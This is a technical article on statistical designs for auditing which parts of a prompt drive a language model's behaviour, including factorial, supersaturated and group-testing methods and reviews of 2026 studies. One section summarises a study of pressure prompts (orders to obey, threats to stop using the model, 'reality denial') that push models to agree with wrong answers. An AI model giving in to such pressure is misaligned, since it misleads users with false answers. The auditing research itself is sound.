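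An auditor can run the two batches of a foldover on different days, provided the plan is fixed in advance and the model's behaviour does not depend on the day. If the provider updates the model between batches and every rate rises equally, the estimates of the main effects are unaffected, because each part is present in half of each batch. If the update changes the effects themselves, the interactions may no longer cancel.

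### Plackett–Burman designs

The number of runs in the designs above is always a power of two, so eight parts already need 16 runs. Plackett–Burman designs, published in 1946, exist for most multiples of four and test up to n − 1 factors in n runs. The 12-run version takes up to 11 parts. Its first row is

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Each of the next ten rows is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last sign moved to the front. The twelfth row is all minuses.

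All 11 main effects are uncorrelated with each other. An interaction between two parts has a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3 with the main effect of every part outside the pair, which statisticians call partial aliasing. If A and B interact by 6 points, the interaction adds an error of 2 points, positive or negative, to the estimated effect of each of the nine other parts. In the eight-run design, it added an error of 6 points to the estimate for one part.

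Small errors in nine main effects are less likely than one large error to make an irrelevant part look important. But each main effect is now partially aliased with 45 two-factor interactions, and the errors from several moderate ones can add up. Because the aliasing is only partial, a regression can often separate a few large interactions from the main effects. According to *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008), any four columns of the 12-run design are enough to estimate all four main effects and all six two-factor interactions, if higher-order effects are negligible. If a screen of 11 parts leaves four that seem to matter, the auditor can look for interactions among them without sending another query.

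Experimenters usually screen many factors and then study the ones they select. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) describes a drug-formulation study that screened eight factors in 12 runs, then tested three of them in a full factorial of eight runs. The study used 20 runs in total, while a full design in all eight factors would have needed 256.

For a prompt audit, a Plackett–Burman design fits best with 8 to 11 parts, or 16 to 23, when each run is expensive. Adding a foldover also keeps two-factor interactions from biasing the main-effect estimates. With 11 parts, the folded-over design takes 24 runs, while a regular resolution IV design would take 32. The R package *MOODE* (2024) can search for designs that give up some precision in the main effects to reduce bias from omitted interactions.

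### Factors with more than two levels

Some features of a prompt are quantities, such as the number of worked examples or the number of times a user repeats a claim. Testing a quantity at only two levels cannot reveal a curved response, such as when four examples help more than either none or eight. A definitive screening design tests each factor at three levels, coded −1, 0 and +1. Each pair of runs sets one factor to its middle level and the others to their extremes, and the second run swaps the high and low levels of the first. One further run sets every factor to its middle level.

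Six factors take 13 runs this way. Vazquez, Goos and Schoen (2025) explain in *Constructing Large Orthogonal Minimally Aliased Response Surface Designs by Concatenating Two Definitive Screening Designs* that the minimum is 2d + 1 runs for an even number of factors d and 2d + 3 for an odd number. The mirror images keep the straight-line effects free of both curvature and two-factor interactions. Curvature and interactions are harder to tell from each other. With six factors, Vazquez and colleagues' formulas imply a correlation of about 0.47 between one factor's curvature and an interaction of two others. They reduce this kind of overlap by joining two such designs, which takes about twice as many runs.

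Pairing each run with its mirror image also limits how many interactions a design can estimate, because each pair provides only one measurement of the effects that reversal leaves unchanged. *Constructing Large Orthogonal Minimally Aliased Response Surface Designs Through Enumeration and Combination of Weighing Designs* (2026) calculates that a 96-run foldover can fit all main effects, curvatures and two-factor interactions for at most nine factors. If the only limit were that a design needs at least as many runs as coefficients, 96 runs would be enough for 12 factors.

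Definitive screening designs suit audits that vary amounts, because they test each factor at a middle level as well as at its extremes. A passage that is either present or absent has no middle level, but statisticians have extended the designs to mix two-level and continuous factors. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) used 25 runs to study ten inputs of a numerical model, and found that a few main effects, interactions and curvatures explained over 99% of the variation. A few effects will rarely explain that much of the variation in a language model's replies.

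Other factors have several levels in no natural order, such as whether the user claims to be a doctor, a nurse or a patient, and orthogonal arrays can handle these. One well-known array tests seven three-level factors and one two-level factor in 18 runs, instead of the 4,374 needed to test every combination. For any two factors, each combination of their levels appears equally often, so the main effects can be estimated separately, but interactions can bias the estimates.

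If no array has the right numbers of levels, a computer can choose the runs. The most common criterion is D-optimality, which means choosing the runs that make a prespecified model's estimates jointly as precise as possible. The listening experiment in *Emotional expression in music* had seven factors with two to six levels each, or 14,400 combinations. It used a D-optimal algorithm to choose a manageable set in which each factor's levels, and the combinations of levels for each pair of factors, appeared about equally often.

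### More parts than runs

An auditor may have only 32 runs to test a long context of 98 sentences. A design with too few runs to estimate every main effect is called supersaturated, and some of its columns must overlap. To measure the overlap between two columns, statisticians multiply them run by run and add up the products. The sum, s, equals the number of runs times the columns' correlation. A good design has a small E(s²), which is the average of s² over all pairs of columns.

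For random masks, E(s²) equals the number of runs on average, so it is 32 here. Bulutoglu and Cheng (2004), in *Construction of E(s^2)-optimal supersaturated designs*, state a lower bound for any design with m factors in n runs in which each factor is present in exactly half the runs:

E(s²) ≥ n²(m − n + 1) / ((n − 1)(m − 1)).

With m = 98 and n = 32, this is 1,024 × 67/(31 × 97), or about 22.8. A sharper bound that Bulutoglu and Cheng derive gives 22.9. Here are the sharper bounds for three sizes of context, each with 32 runs:

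| Parts | Average E(s²) of random masks | Lower bound for a balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 8.5 |
| 98 | 32 | 22.9 |
| 872 | 32 | 31.9 |

For 98 sentences, even an ideal design would only reduce the typical correlation between two columns from about 0.18 to 0.15. An auditor could get the same reduction by adding about 13 random masks. Planning therefore gains little with 98 sentences and practically nothing with 872. It helps more when the parts only slightly outnumber the runs.

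The criterion used to build a planned design also seems to matter little. *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) simulated designs with 22 to 26 factors in 12 to 18 runs, built under three criteria, and found very similar results for all three. It did not include purely random designs.

Planning could reduce the largest correlation between columns more than the average correlation. In a random set of this size, the largest correlation usually exceeds 0.6, while the best-known lower limit for any set of this size is about 0.15.

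Experimenters can also construct small supersaturated designs directly. A method that Wu published in 1993 uses partial aliasing. The interaction columns of the 12-run Plackett–Burman design differ from all its main-effect columns, so the experimenter can assign new factors to ten of them and test 21 factors in 12 runs. The resulting design has the lowest possible E(s²), 6.9. *On the E(s^2)-optimality of two-level supersaturated designs constructed using Wu's method* (2025) proves that further designs of this type are optimal.

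### Screening in rounds

Choosing the runs in stages may save more than optimising a single batch. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. Make about half as many runs as there are candidate factors.
2. Fit a LASSO and rank the factors by the size of their coefficients.
3. Find the largest gap in the ranking. Accept the factors above it, and hold each one from then on at the level that raises the response.
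4. Discard the lowest-ranked of the other factors.
5. Make a smaller batch of runs with the factors that remain, and repeat until a round accepts nothing new or no candidates are left.

In one simulated example with 80 factors, the method found all five that mattered in 49 runs. The first round used 40 runs, accepted two factors and discarded 64. The second used 7 runs and accepted two more, and the third used 2 runs and accepted the last.

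Over many simulations of that size with strong effects, the method wrongly accepted 2% of the irrelevant factors, while a LASSO fitted to a single batch of the same size accepted 20%. But the method missed 14% of the factors that mattered, while the LASSO missed 3%. With weaker effects, the method missed 43% and the LASSO missed 25%. The method also tends to stop at about six factors, however many there are. When 12 factors mattered, it missed about 60% of them with strong effects and about 70% with weaker ones.

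Han and colleagues designed the method for industrial optimisation, where every extra factor makes the next experiment larger. In an audit, missing a factor is usually worse than raising a false alarm because, as Woods and Lewis point out, nobody investigates a factor that the screen has missed, whereas a few follow-up queries can expose a false alarm. Repeated information would also cause a problem. If two passages contain the same date and the first round accepts one, that passage stays in every later prompt. The other copy then makes no difference, so the method would probably discard it.

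The evidence so far comes from simulations and a standard test function for groundwater flow. The default version fails when interactions dominate the response, because it ranks factors with an additive model.

### Where prompts strain the classical designs

Classical designs assume that the experimenter can combine factors freely, but a prompt may have room for only a few parts at a time. With 15 optional instructions, a balanced two-level design puts seven or eight in a typical run, and some designs include a run with all 15. Models tend to follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, so the estimated effects would apply to overloaded prompts that nobody intends to use.

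Drug screening has a similar problem, because a well can hold only a limited number of compounds. *Large Row-Constrained Supersaturated Designs for High-throughput Screening* (Smucker, Wright and colleagues, 2024) builds supersaturated designs that limit the number of compounds per well. For 144 compounds in 96 wells, setting the limit anywhere above about half the compounds did not measurably worsen the design. In simulations with a single active compound, 5 or 10 compounds per well were enough to find it reliably if its effect was large. This is encouraging for an auditor who has to keep each prompt short and expects one passage to be responsible.

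Some parts of a prompt make sense only together. An instruction to follow the format of the example above is meaningless without the example, and a tool result looks odd without the request that produced it. The simplest solution is to treat the two parts as one factor, but then the auditor can't separate their effects. The auditor can also remove the impossible combinations from the list of candidate runs and use a D-optimal algorithm to choose from the rest. The columns of the resulting design will usually be somewhat correlated.

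Most audits keep the parts in a fixed order, so their results hold only for that order. An auditor can vary the order with an order-of-addition design. A common model for these designs has one two-level factor for each pair of parts, recording which of the two comes first. Five parts have 120 possible orders and 10 pairs. Reversing an order flips all ten factors, so it works like a foldover. *Exact optimality of augmented order-of-addition designs* (2026) shows that a design that pairs each order with its reverse needs at least 20 runs for five parts, and finds five essentially different designs of that size that are equally good by the D-optimality criterion. *Space-filling foldover designs for order-of-addition experiments under Kendall tau distance criteria* (2026) also pairs each order with its reverse, but chooses runs that differ in the order of as many pairs of parts as possible. Neither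 approach is practical for a long context, because 98 sentences have 4,753 pairs.

### A fixed number of parts per run

When every prompt should contain the same small number of parts, the auditor can build that constraint into the design. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which each of n runs contains exactly k of p parts, and tests them on 15 prompt instructions. Ideally, each part appears in nk/p runs and each pair of parts appears together in nk(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)) runs.

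The first seven runs of the seven-part table are perfectly balanced. Each run contains three parts, each part appears in three runs, and each pair of parts appears together in one run. This is possible only for certain sizes. With six parts taken three at a time in seven runs, the best possible design has each part in three or four runs and each pair together in one or two. Xie and colleagues use a computer to find designs for other sizes. Their algorithm starts from random sets of k parts and repeatedly swaps a part in a run for one that is not in it, whenever the swap improves the balance.

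These designs identify the parts' effects only relative to one another. Suppose each run includes three of seven parts. If A adds 10 points, the other six parts do nothing, and the rate without any parts is 20%, then a run has a rate of 30% with A and 20% without it. The rates are the same if A adds 8 points, each of the others subtracts 2, and the rate without any parts is 26%. A run with A then has a rate of 26 + 8 − 2 − 2 = 30%, and a run without it has 26 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 20%, so no run of three parts can distinguish the two cases. In general, when every run includes k parts, adding a constant to every part's effect and subtracting k times that constant from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged.

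Xie and colleagues deal with this by making the effects sum to zero, so that a positive effect means "better than the average part". This is enough to choose the best three instructions from a list, but not to decide whether an instruction is better than none or whether a passage makes a harmful answer more likely. Sparsity can help, because an auditor who believes that most parts do nothing will prefer the explanation with one non-zero effect to the one with seven.

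The auditor can also add runs with a different number of parts. Restoring run 8, which contains all seven, brings back the original eight-run design and its estimates of absolute effects. But this assumes that each part has the same effect in a prompt of seven parts as in a prompt of three, and the auditor limited the number of parts because that was in doubt. A few runs with two or four parts would rely less on that assumption.

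## What happened when designed experiments were tried on prompts?

Two experiments from 2026 compare planned designs with random ones on real prompts. Both report that the planned designs did better, but the evidence is thin. Four other studies use factorial designs without comparing them with random ones, so we can't tell from them whether planning saves queries. They do show how strongly the parts of a prompt interact, which affects the choice of design.

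### Fifteen instructions in 21 prompts

Xie and colleagues tested their designs, which put the same number of parts in every prompt, on instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The 15 candidate parts included "Think through this step by step", a worked example and a request to verify the answer. Each prompt contained three parts, which allows 455 combinations, and each design included 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered the same 200 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark under every prompt, so each design used 4,200 queries. The response variable was the percentage of problems the model got right.

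For three of the designs, the researchers used simulations in which three, four or five instructions mattered to tune the weight given to balancing single instructions versus pairs. A fourth design weighted the two equally. The comparison designs included some built on other criteria and one random design.

For each design, the researchers selected instructions with a LASSO and refitted the effects of those it kept. They also fitted an ordinary regression to all 15 instructions. The last column below counts the instructions that the LASSO selected and that were also significant at the 5% level in the ordinary regression. The standard-error ratio is the largest standard error among the 15 effects divided by the smallest, so the ideal is 1.

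| Design | Uneven appearances | Uneven pairs | Standard-error ratio | Variation explained after selection | Instructions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for three | 0 | 34 | 1.26 | 91% | 3 |
| Tuned for four | 0 | 24 | 1.16 | 86% | 4 |
| Tuned for five | 0 | 46 | 1.37 | 61% | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 28 | 1.21 | 18% | 1 |
| Least average overlap between columns | 2 | 26 | 1.18 | 41% | 2 |
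| Greedy construction | 2 | 54 | 7.63 | 66% | 0 |
| Random | 40 | 138 | 2.87 | 52% | 1 |

The tuned designs estimated all 15 effects about equally well, unlike the random design. The random design's unevenness is expected, because in 21 random prompts each instruction appears 4.2 times on average with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a few instructions will probably appear only once or twice. But planning does not guarantee even precision, since the greedy design's ratio was far worse than the random design's.

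The evidence that planning finds more of the important instructions is weaker. Xie and colleagues write that each tuned design recovered three or four instructions, but their table lists none for the design tuned for five. The equal-weights design was as balanced as the tuned ones, yet it found no more important instructions than the random design and explained much less of the variation.

Any advantage therefore came from the tuning, which used extra data. To estimate plausible effect sizes, the researchers first ran the bare prompt and each instruction on its own, on 50 problems each. This pilot took 16 × 50 = 800 queries, enough to test four more prompts in the random design.

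There may also be an error in the significance tests. A regression with 15 coefficients on 21 runs leaves 6 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, but the paper reports 10. If the tests used 10, they required an effect of 2.23 standard errors instead of the correct 2.45, and some of the instructions counted as found might not be significant. The full regressions explained 74–95% of the variation, but a regression of this size would explain about 70% of the variation in pure noise.

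### The check on new problems

Xie and colleagues then used each design's estimates to build two new prompts, one with the three instructions that seemed most helpful and one with the three that seemed most harmful. They tested both prompts ten times on 100 new problems, using different samples each time. With no added instructions, the model got about 83% right.

| Design | Gain from the "helpful" prompt (points) | Standard error |
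|---|---|---|
| Tuned for five | +1.80 | 1.61 |
| Tuned for four | +1.10 | 1.26 |
| Random | +1.10 | 1.29 |
| Equal weights | −0.40 | not stated |
| Greedy construction | −2.10 | not stated |

The random design matched one tuned design and was within the margin of error of the other. None of the three gains is clearly different from zero. The design tuned for three, which had fitted the original data best, produced no gain.

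The designs were much better at predicting "harmful" prompts. Eight of the nine produced one that lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points, and the exception was again the design tuned for three. Almost any design can find effects this large, and even the random design's prompt lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Nearly every design ranked the same two instructions among the worst, one to define variables and set up equations and the other to organise the information in a table.

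Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's success to chance, because its screening results gave no reason to trust its ranking in advance. That is a fair warning to anyone who has to act on such results, but it applies equally to the design tuned for five, which had the highest gain even though it identified no significant instructions.

The experiment also used only one random design, and another one could have done much better or worse. A stronger comparison would test all 455 combinations on the 200 problems. This would take 91,000 queries, a little over twice as many as the ten designs in the experiment used. Simulating thousands of random and planned designs from the stored answers would then show how often each kind finds the right instructions.

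### Stopping early when a prompt makes little difference

A company testing prompt templates wants to stop paying for queries once it is clear that a change is too small to matter. In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) look for the design that reaches that point soonest.

In one experiment, a DeepSeek model had to prove a standard result in statistics, that the sample mean is the best unbiased estimate of a normal distribution's mean. The two factors under study were whether the model's role was stated before or after the problem and whether the prompt included formulas. Two background factors were the prompt's length and how precisely it described the role. The 16 combinations, with eight responses each, gave a pool of 128 responses. Fixed rules awarded up to six points for the steps of the proof, and the outcome measured was this score minus one point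 per 1,000 tokens used.

The stopping rule uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from a batch of data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis was that the two effects were large, meaning that their combined size √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²) was at least 0.5, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the regression coefficients of role placement and formulas. The experimenter multiplies the e-values of successive batches and stops when the product reaches 20. If the effects are large, the chance of ever stopping by mistake is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter checks.

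The proposed design keeps the columns of the two studied factors uncorrelated with each other, with the background factors, and with the interactions between studied and background factors. It stopped after four of the eight batches. The logarithm of its product was 3.14, just above the threshold of ln 20 ≈ 3.00. The other three procedures used all eight batches without reaching a conclusion:

- The random design ended at −14.24.
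- An adaptive design, which shifted its runs towards the direction of the effect estimated so far, ended at 1.64.
- The same adaptive design with a different test ended at −11.43. Yu and colleagues included this version as a warning, because the test does not control the error rate.

The experiment gives one result per procedure, all from one pool of responses, and the winning design barely met the threshold. The random procedure also used a different test from the proposed procedure, so the experiment cannot show how much of its failure came from random runs.

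The accompanying simulations suggest that choosing runs at random added little error. With 256 observations, the squared error of the estimated effects was 0.0080 for the proposed design and 0.0257 for the random one, about three times as large. But the proposed design set each studied factor to −1 or +1, while the random design drew levels from anywhere in that range. Levels drawn uniformly from the range provide a third as much information as the extremes, which alone would raise the error from about 0.0078 to 0.0234. That leaves an increase of only about 10% to be explained by accidental correlations between columns. The formula for the added error from random runs, n/(n − p − 2), gives about 7% for this simulation's 14 terms. An auditor who keeps or deletes passages at random already uses the extreme levels, so the threefold gap would not apply.

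A regression on all 128 responses gave coefficients of −0.055 for placing the role after the problem and 0.283 for including formulas. Yu and colleagues conclude that both effects are probably too small to be worth optimising, and describe their 0.5 threshold as about half a point on the proof score. But the levels were coded −1 and +1, so adding formulas raised the measure by twice 0.283, or about 0.57 points. Stopping was correct for the hypothesis as they wrote it, but a manager who cared about half-point improvements would have wanted to continue.

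### Format, persona and urgency

The remaining studies used factorial designs to learn about models. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three factors that often appear together in commercial prompts. The output format was free, JSON or XML. The system prompt assigned no persona, a generic developer or a senior expert. The request expressed no urgency, expressed moderate urgency, or described an emergency with a threat of job loss. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, for 22,140 queries.

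The main result concerns what they call the three-way interaction. For each prompt with all three constraints, they predicted the pass rate by adding the effect of each constraint on its own to the bare prompt's pass rate, then subtracted this prediction from the actual rate. The difference averaged −7.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 and +1.3 for the two GPT-4.1 models. They left out the reasoning model o3-mini because its bare-prompt pass rate was unusually low (59.8%), and almost any constraint raised it by 20 points or more.

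This difference is not a three-way interaction in the usual sense, because it also contains all three two-way interactions. The published averages are enough to separate them. For GPT-4o-mini, they imply these pass rates:

| Constraints in the prompt | Predicted by adding single effects | Actual average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and persona | 77.1% | 78.4% | +1.3 |
| Format and urgency | 89.0% | 79.0% | −10.0 |
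| Persona and urgency | 79.6% | 80.6% | +1.0 |
| All three | 86.0% | 78.4% | −7.6 |

The three two-way differences add up to −7.7, so the three-way interaction itself is zero to within rounding. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about +1 point. The whole shortfall comes from pairs of constraints, which in GPT-4o-mini means format and urgency. An auditor could have found it by testing the nine combinations of those two factors. A resolution III fraction would have been risky, because it could have made this interaction look like an effect of the persona.

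Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall "degradation", but they measure it against the predicted pass rate, not the bare prompt's. A required format alone raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 73.8% to about 80%, and urgency alone raised it to about 83%. The two together gave 79%, so their gains were not additive. In the most extreme case (JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency), the pass rate was 73.2%, which is 12.2 points below the prediction but only 0.6 below the bare prompt.

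All eight three-constraint prompts scored below their predictions on GPT-4o-mini, but the eight results are not independent. Each difference equals the actual rate, minus the three single-constraint rates, plus twice the bare-prompt rate, so if the bare prompt scored 2 points below its true rate by chance on these 164 problems, all eight differences would shift by −4 points. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare pairs of prompts and do not test the interaction. The strongest result for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.004) comes from comparing the best single-constraint prompt with the worst three-constraint prompt, a choice that exaggerates the difference.

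### Pressure to agree with a wrong answer

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, studied prompts that push a model to defer to the user. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any of four kinds of pressure:

- Directive control orders the model to obey and not to argue.
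- Personal derogation suggests that a disappointing answer would prove the model less capable than people think.
- Conditional approval promises continued use in return for the desired answer.
- Reality denial tells the model to treat the user's description of reality as correct.

These five factors give 32 prompts. The researchers applied them to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese and tested six models. They measured how often each model answered correctly and how often it gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer.

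Putting the user's satisfaction first lowered accuracy on all six models. Among the four kinds of pressure, reality denial had the largest effect on four of the six models. On GPT-5, it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 109 and divided the odds of a correct answer by about 36. On three open Qwen3 models, it multiplied the odds of giving in by between 3 and 5. (On the log scale, these main effects are twice the published coefficients.)

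Other effects changed direction from one model to another. Directive control multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by nearly 7, but it cut the odds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max by more than 40% and made both more accurate. An auditor therefore can't screen factors on one model and assume that the same ones matter, or work in the same direction, on another.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main effect of reality denial was small and not statistically significant, but the direction of the effect depended on the system prompt. Reality denial multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the system prompt put accuracy first and by about 0.4 when it put satisfaction first. The study by Ping and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which the effect of invented sources changed direction with the timing of the false claim.

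An and colleagues could have estimated every interaction among their five factors with their 32 prompts, but their regression includes only the interactions between the system prompt and each kind of pressure. They don't report whether two kinds of pressure strengthen each other, although this could be estimated from their data. A resolution V fraction with 16 prompts would have separated the main effects and all ten two-factor interactions, and saved about 480,000 queries per model. The loss of precision would hardly have mattered with so many questions per prompt.

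### The order and labels of the options

Some factors are of no interest in themselves but can still distort an audit. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was more similar to the first. They drew the sets at random, so GPT-4 should not have systematically favored either of the last two. They varied five things: which of the two sets came first, which label each had, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it asked for an explanation. They ran all 32 combinations on 180 triplets of sets.

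The 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time, and it chose option B over option C 74% of the time. These biases interacted. The model chose the first option 54% of the time when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols, so a researcher who switched to symbols to avoid the preference for B would have made the order bias much worse. The most natural version of the prompt, which lists the sets as A, B and C and asks which is closer, was also the most biased, and the model chose B 92% of the time.

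In a second experiment with 64,800 prompts, GPT-4 still favoured the first option after being warned that the order was random. It chose that option 63.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% when told that the user had chosen the order. The same statements made Llama 3.1 favour the second option.

Running all 32 prompts on each triplet and taking the majority answer did work. Brucks and Toubia found that the set they had arbitrarily numbered 2 was then chosen 50.0% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.1% with Llama 3.1. This follows largely from the design, because each set comes first in exactly half the prompts, so a preference for the first position helps both sets equally, however strong it is.

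If an auditor instead gave a model with GPT-4's order bias 32 random versions of one question, the rate at which the model chose a given set would typically be off by about 2 points by chance. Over 180 questions, with new random versions for each, the average would typically be off by only about 0.2 points. Balancing therefore matters most when a decision depends on a single question, such as which of two candidates to hire. It can also take little work, because the four combinations of order and label are enough to cancel both biases. Brucks and Toubia recommend using at least these four when the full design is too much work.

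### Four add-ons for a coding agent

A fractional design has also helped researchers decide which tools to give a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to complete a task. Ho and colleagues wanted an agent to write input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. They tested four add-ons: a search tool for the documentation, a cheat sheet in the system prompt, a checking tool that the agent could choose to use, and a mandatory check that stopped it from finishing with invalid files. They ran eight of the 16 possible combinations, which formed a resolution IV design, three times each on 17 tasks. They scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to correct ones.

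| Add-on | Main effect on GEOS | Main effect on OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | −0.037 | +0.005 |
| Cheat sheet | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Optional checking tool | +0.011 | +0.007 |
| Mandatory check | −0.008 | +0.168 |

The standard error of each GEOS effect, estimated from the spread between repeated runs, is about 0.009. The search tool therefore made the files worse, and the other three add-ons had no clear effect. The design also gives three interaction estimates, of −0.010, +0.007 and +0.002. Each combines the interactions of two pairs of add-ons, which the design can't separate, but this matters little here because all three estimates are small.

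Ho and colleagues nevertheless describe the mandatory check as the strongest component on GEOS. They base this on ten harder tasks, where the bare agent scored 0.720 and the add-ons helped it avoid occasional unusable files. But they tried only a few hand-picked combinations on those tasks, so they could not calculate main effects. Combining the cheat sheet with the optional tool, without the mandatory check, raised the score to 0.768, a gain more than half as large as the biggest they measured.

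The evidence for the mandatory check is much stronger on OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow. When the same eight combinations were run once each on 30 tasks, the four with the mandatory check scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697. Eight runs were plenty because the check had by far the largest effect and the factors barely interacted.

For a third simulator, LAMMPS, which models the motion of molecules, the researchers abandoned the balanced design and ran six combinations per model on nine tasks. Every combination except the bare agent included the cheat sheet. With a DeepSeek model, the bare agent scored 4.56 out of 10 and the other five combinations averaged 6.69, so Ho and colleagues credited the cheat sheet with the largest effect, +2.13. But each of those five combinations also contained at least one other add-on, so the +2.13 includes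 the effects of those add-ons too.

A regression that fits all four add-ons together to the same six scores gives different estimates. The cheat sheet and the search tool each add about 1.2 points, the optional tool adds about 0.5, and the mandatory check adds about 0.1 instead of the reported 0.91. Even these estimates are fragile, because the cheat sheet's effect depends heavily on the bare agent's single score. The balanced eight-run design would have needed only two more combinations and estimated each add-on's effect from four scores with it and four without.

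## When can group testing find the few passages that matter?

The designs described so far estimate an effect for every part of the prompt. An auditor who only wants to know which two of 128 passages set off a behaviour needs less information and can often get it with far fewer runs. In group testing, the auditor puts many passages into one prompt and records only whether the behaviour appears. If the model behaves consistently and either passage is enough on its own, 14 such tests will find both, compared with 128 runs for leave-one-out.

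### From blood tests to binary splitting

In the 1940s, the US Army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, which few of them had. Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared the whole pool with one test, and only the men in positive pools needed further testing. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) defines the general problem as finding k defective items among n, where a test on a pool is positive if the pool contains at least one defective item.

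When group testing is applied to a prompt, the items are passages and the defective items are the passages that cause the behaviour. To test a group of passages, the auditor deletes all the others and checks whether the behaviour appears. Dorfman's plan would divide 128 passages into 16 pools of eight. If at most two passages cause the behaviour, at most two pools test positive, and testing their 16 members individually brings the total to at most 32 tests.

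Binary splitting does better by using each result to choose the next test. The auditor first keeps only the first 64 passages. If the behaviour appears, at least one cause is among them; otherwise both are in the other half. Repeated halving isolates one cause after seven tests in total. The auditor then removes that passage from the context and finds the other cause in seven more.

No method can do much better. Twelve yes-or-no tests have only 4,096 possible sets of results, too few to distinguish all C(128,2) = 8,128 possible pairs. The auditor therefore needs at least log₂ 8,128 tests, which rounds up to 13. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) gives this counting bound as a theorem for any test with two outcomes. If the number of tests is below the bound by a fixed fraction, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows.

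Binary splitting is adaptive, so the auditor has to wait for each result before sending the next prompt. In a one-shot scheme, the auditor fixes all the groups beforehand and can send every prompt at once. If there is a single cause, this takes no more tests than binary splitting. The auditor numbers the passages from 0 to 127 in binary, and test j contains every passage whose jth digit is 1. The seven results then give the cause's number in binary. If there are two causes, the results combine the digits of both numbers, so passages 1 and 2 (0000001 and 0000010) give the same results as passage 3 (0000011) alone.

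Random groups avoid this but take more tests. The simplest way to read the results, which Tran and colleagues call COMP, rules out every passage that appears in a negative test and flags the rest. If each passage enters each group with probability one third, 45 tests leave about a 9% chance of wrongly flagging a passage. A computer can also check all 8,128 pairs against the results. If each passage enters each group with probability 0.29, 23 tests then leave at most a 9% chance that a wrong pair fits as well as the right one.

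| Scheme for 2 causes among 128 passages | Tests | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 128 | 1 |
| Dorfman's pools of eight | up to 32 | 2 |
| Random groups, read with COMP | 45 (9% error) | 1 |
| Random groups, all pairs checked | 23 (9% error) | 1 |
| Binary splitting | 14 | 14 |
| Counting bound | 13 | – |

Group testing saves tests only when causes are rare. Binary search needs about log₂ n tests to find each cause among n items, so *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) recommends testing items one at a time when there are n/log₂ n or more causes. For 128 passages, that threshold is about 18 causes.

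### When the same prompt gives different answers

A blood test on the same sample usually gives the same result, but a language model may show a behaviour in one reply and not in the next. Suppose the behaviour appears in 80% of replies when a cause is in the prompt and in 20% when none is. The auditor sends each prompt five times and goes by the majority. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five replies mislead, which happens with probability

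10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Fourteen tests at five queries each take 70 queries. With a 5.8% error rate per test, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.942¹⁴, or 57%. One wrong result is usually enough to ruin a binary search, because the auditor discards the half that contains the cause. Using 11 queries per test lowers the error rate to about 1.2% per test and 15% for the whole search, but raises the total to 154 queries.

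Leave-one-out with 11 samples for each of the 128 passages takes 1,408 queries. Even if every one-passage test had the same 1.2% error rate, there would be a 78% chance of at least one mistake. But each mistake would affect only one passage, which the auditor could recheck.

Checking the result of a binary search also takes few queries. The auditor can search with five queries per test, then send a prompt containing only the suspected passage 11 times, and restart the search unless most replies show the behaviour. Each attempt takes 35 + 11 = 46 queries and finds a cause about 66% of the time. Finding both causes this way takes about 140 queries on average, with about a 1% chance of accepting a wrong passage. This takes fewer queries and is more accurate than using 11 queries on every test.

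Majority votes are still wasteful. Wang and Guruswami (2024), in *Isolate and then Identify*, treat each noisy result as a message sent over an unreliable line. If a result is wrong with probability p, it carries at most

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At p = 0.2 this is 0.28 bits, so the 13 bits that identify a pair need about 47 queries. A majority of five carries about 0.68 bits, half of what five queries on five different groups could carry. As with the factorial designs, it's better to spread the queries over many prompts than to repeat a few.

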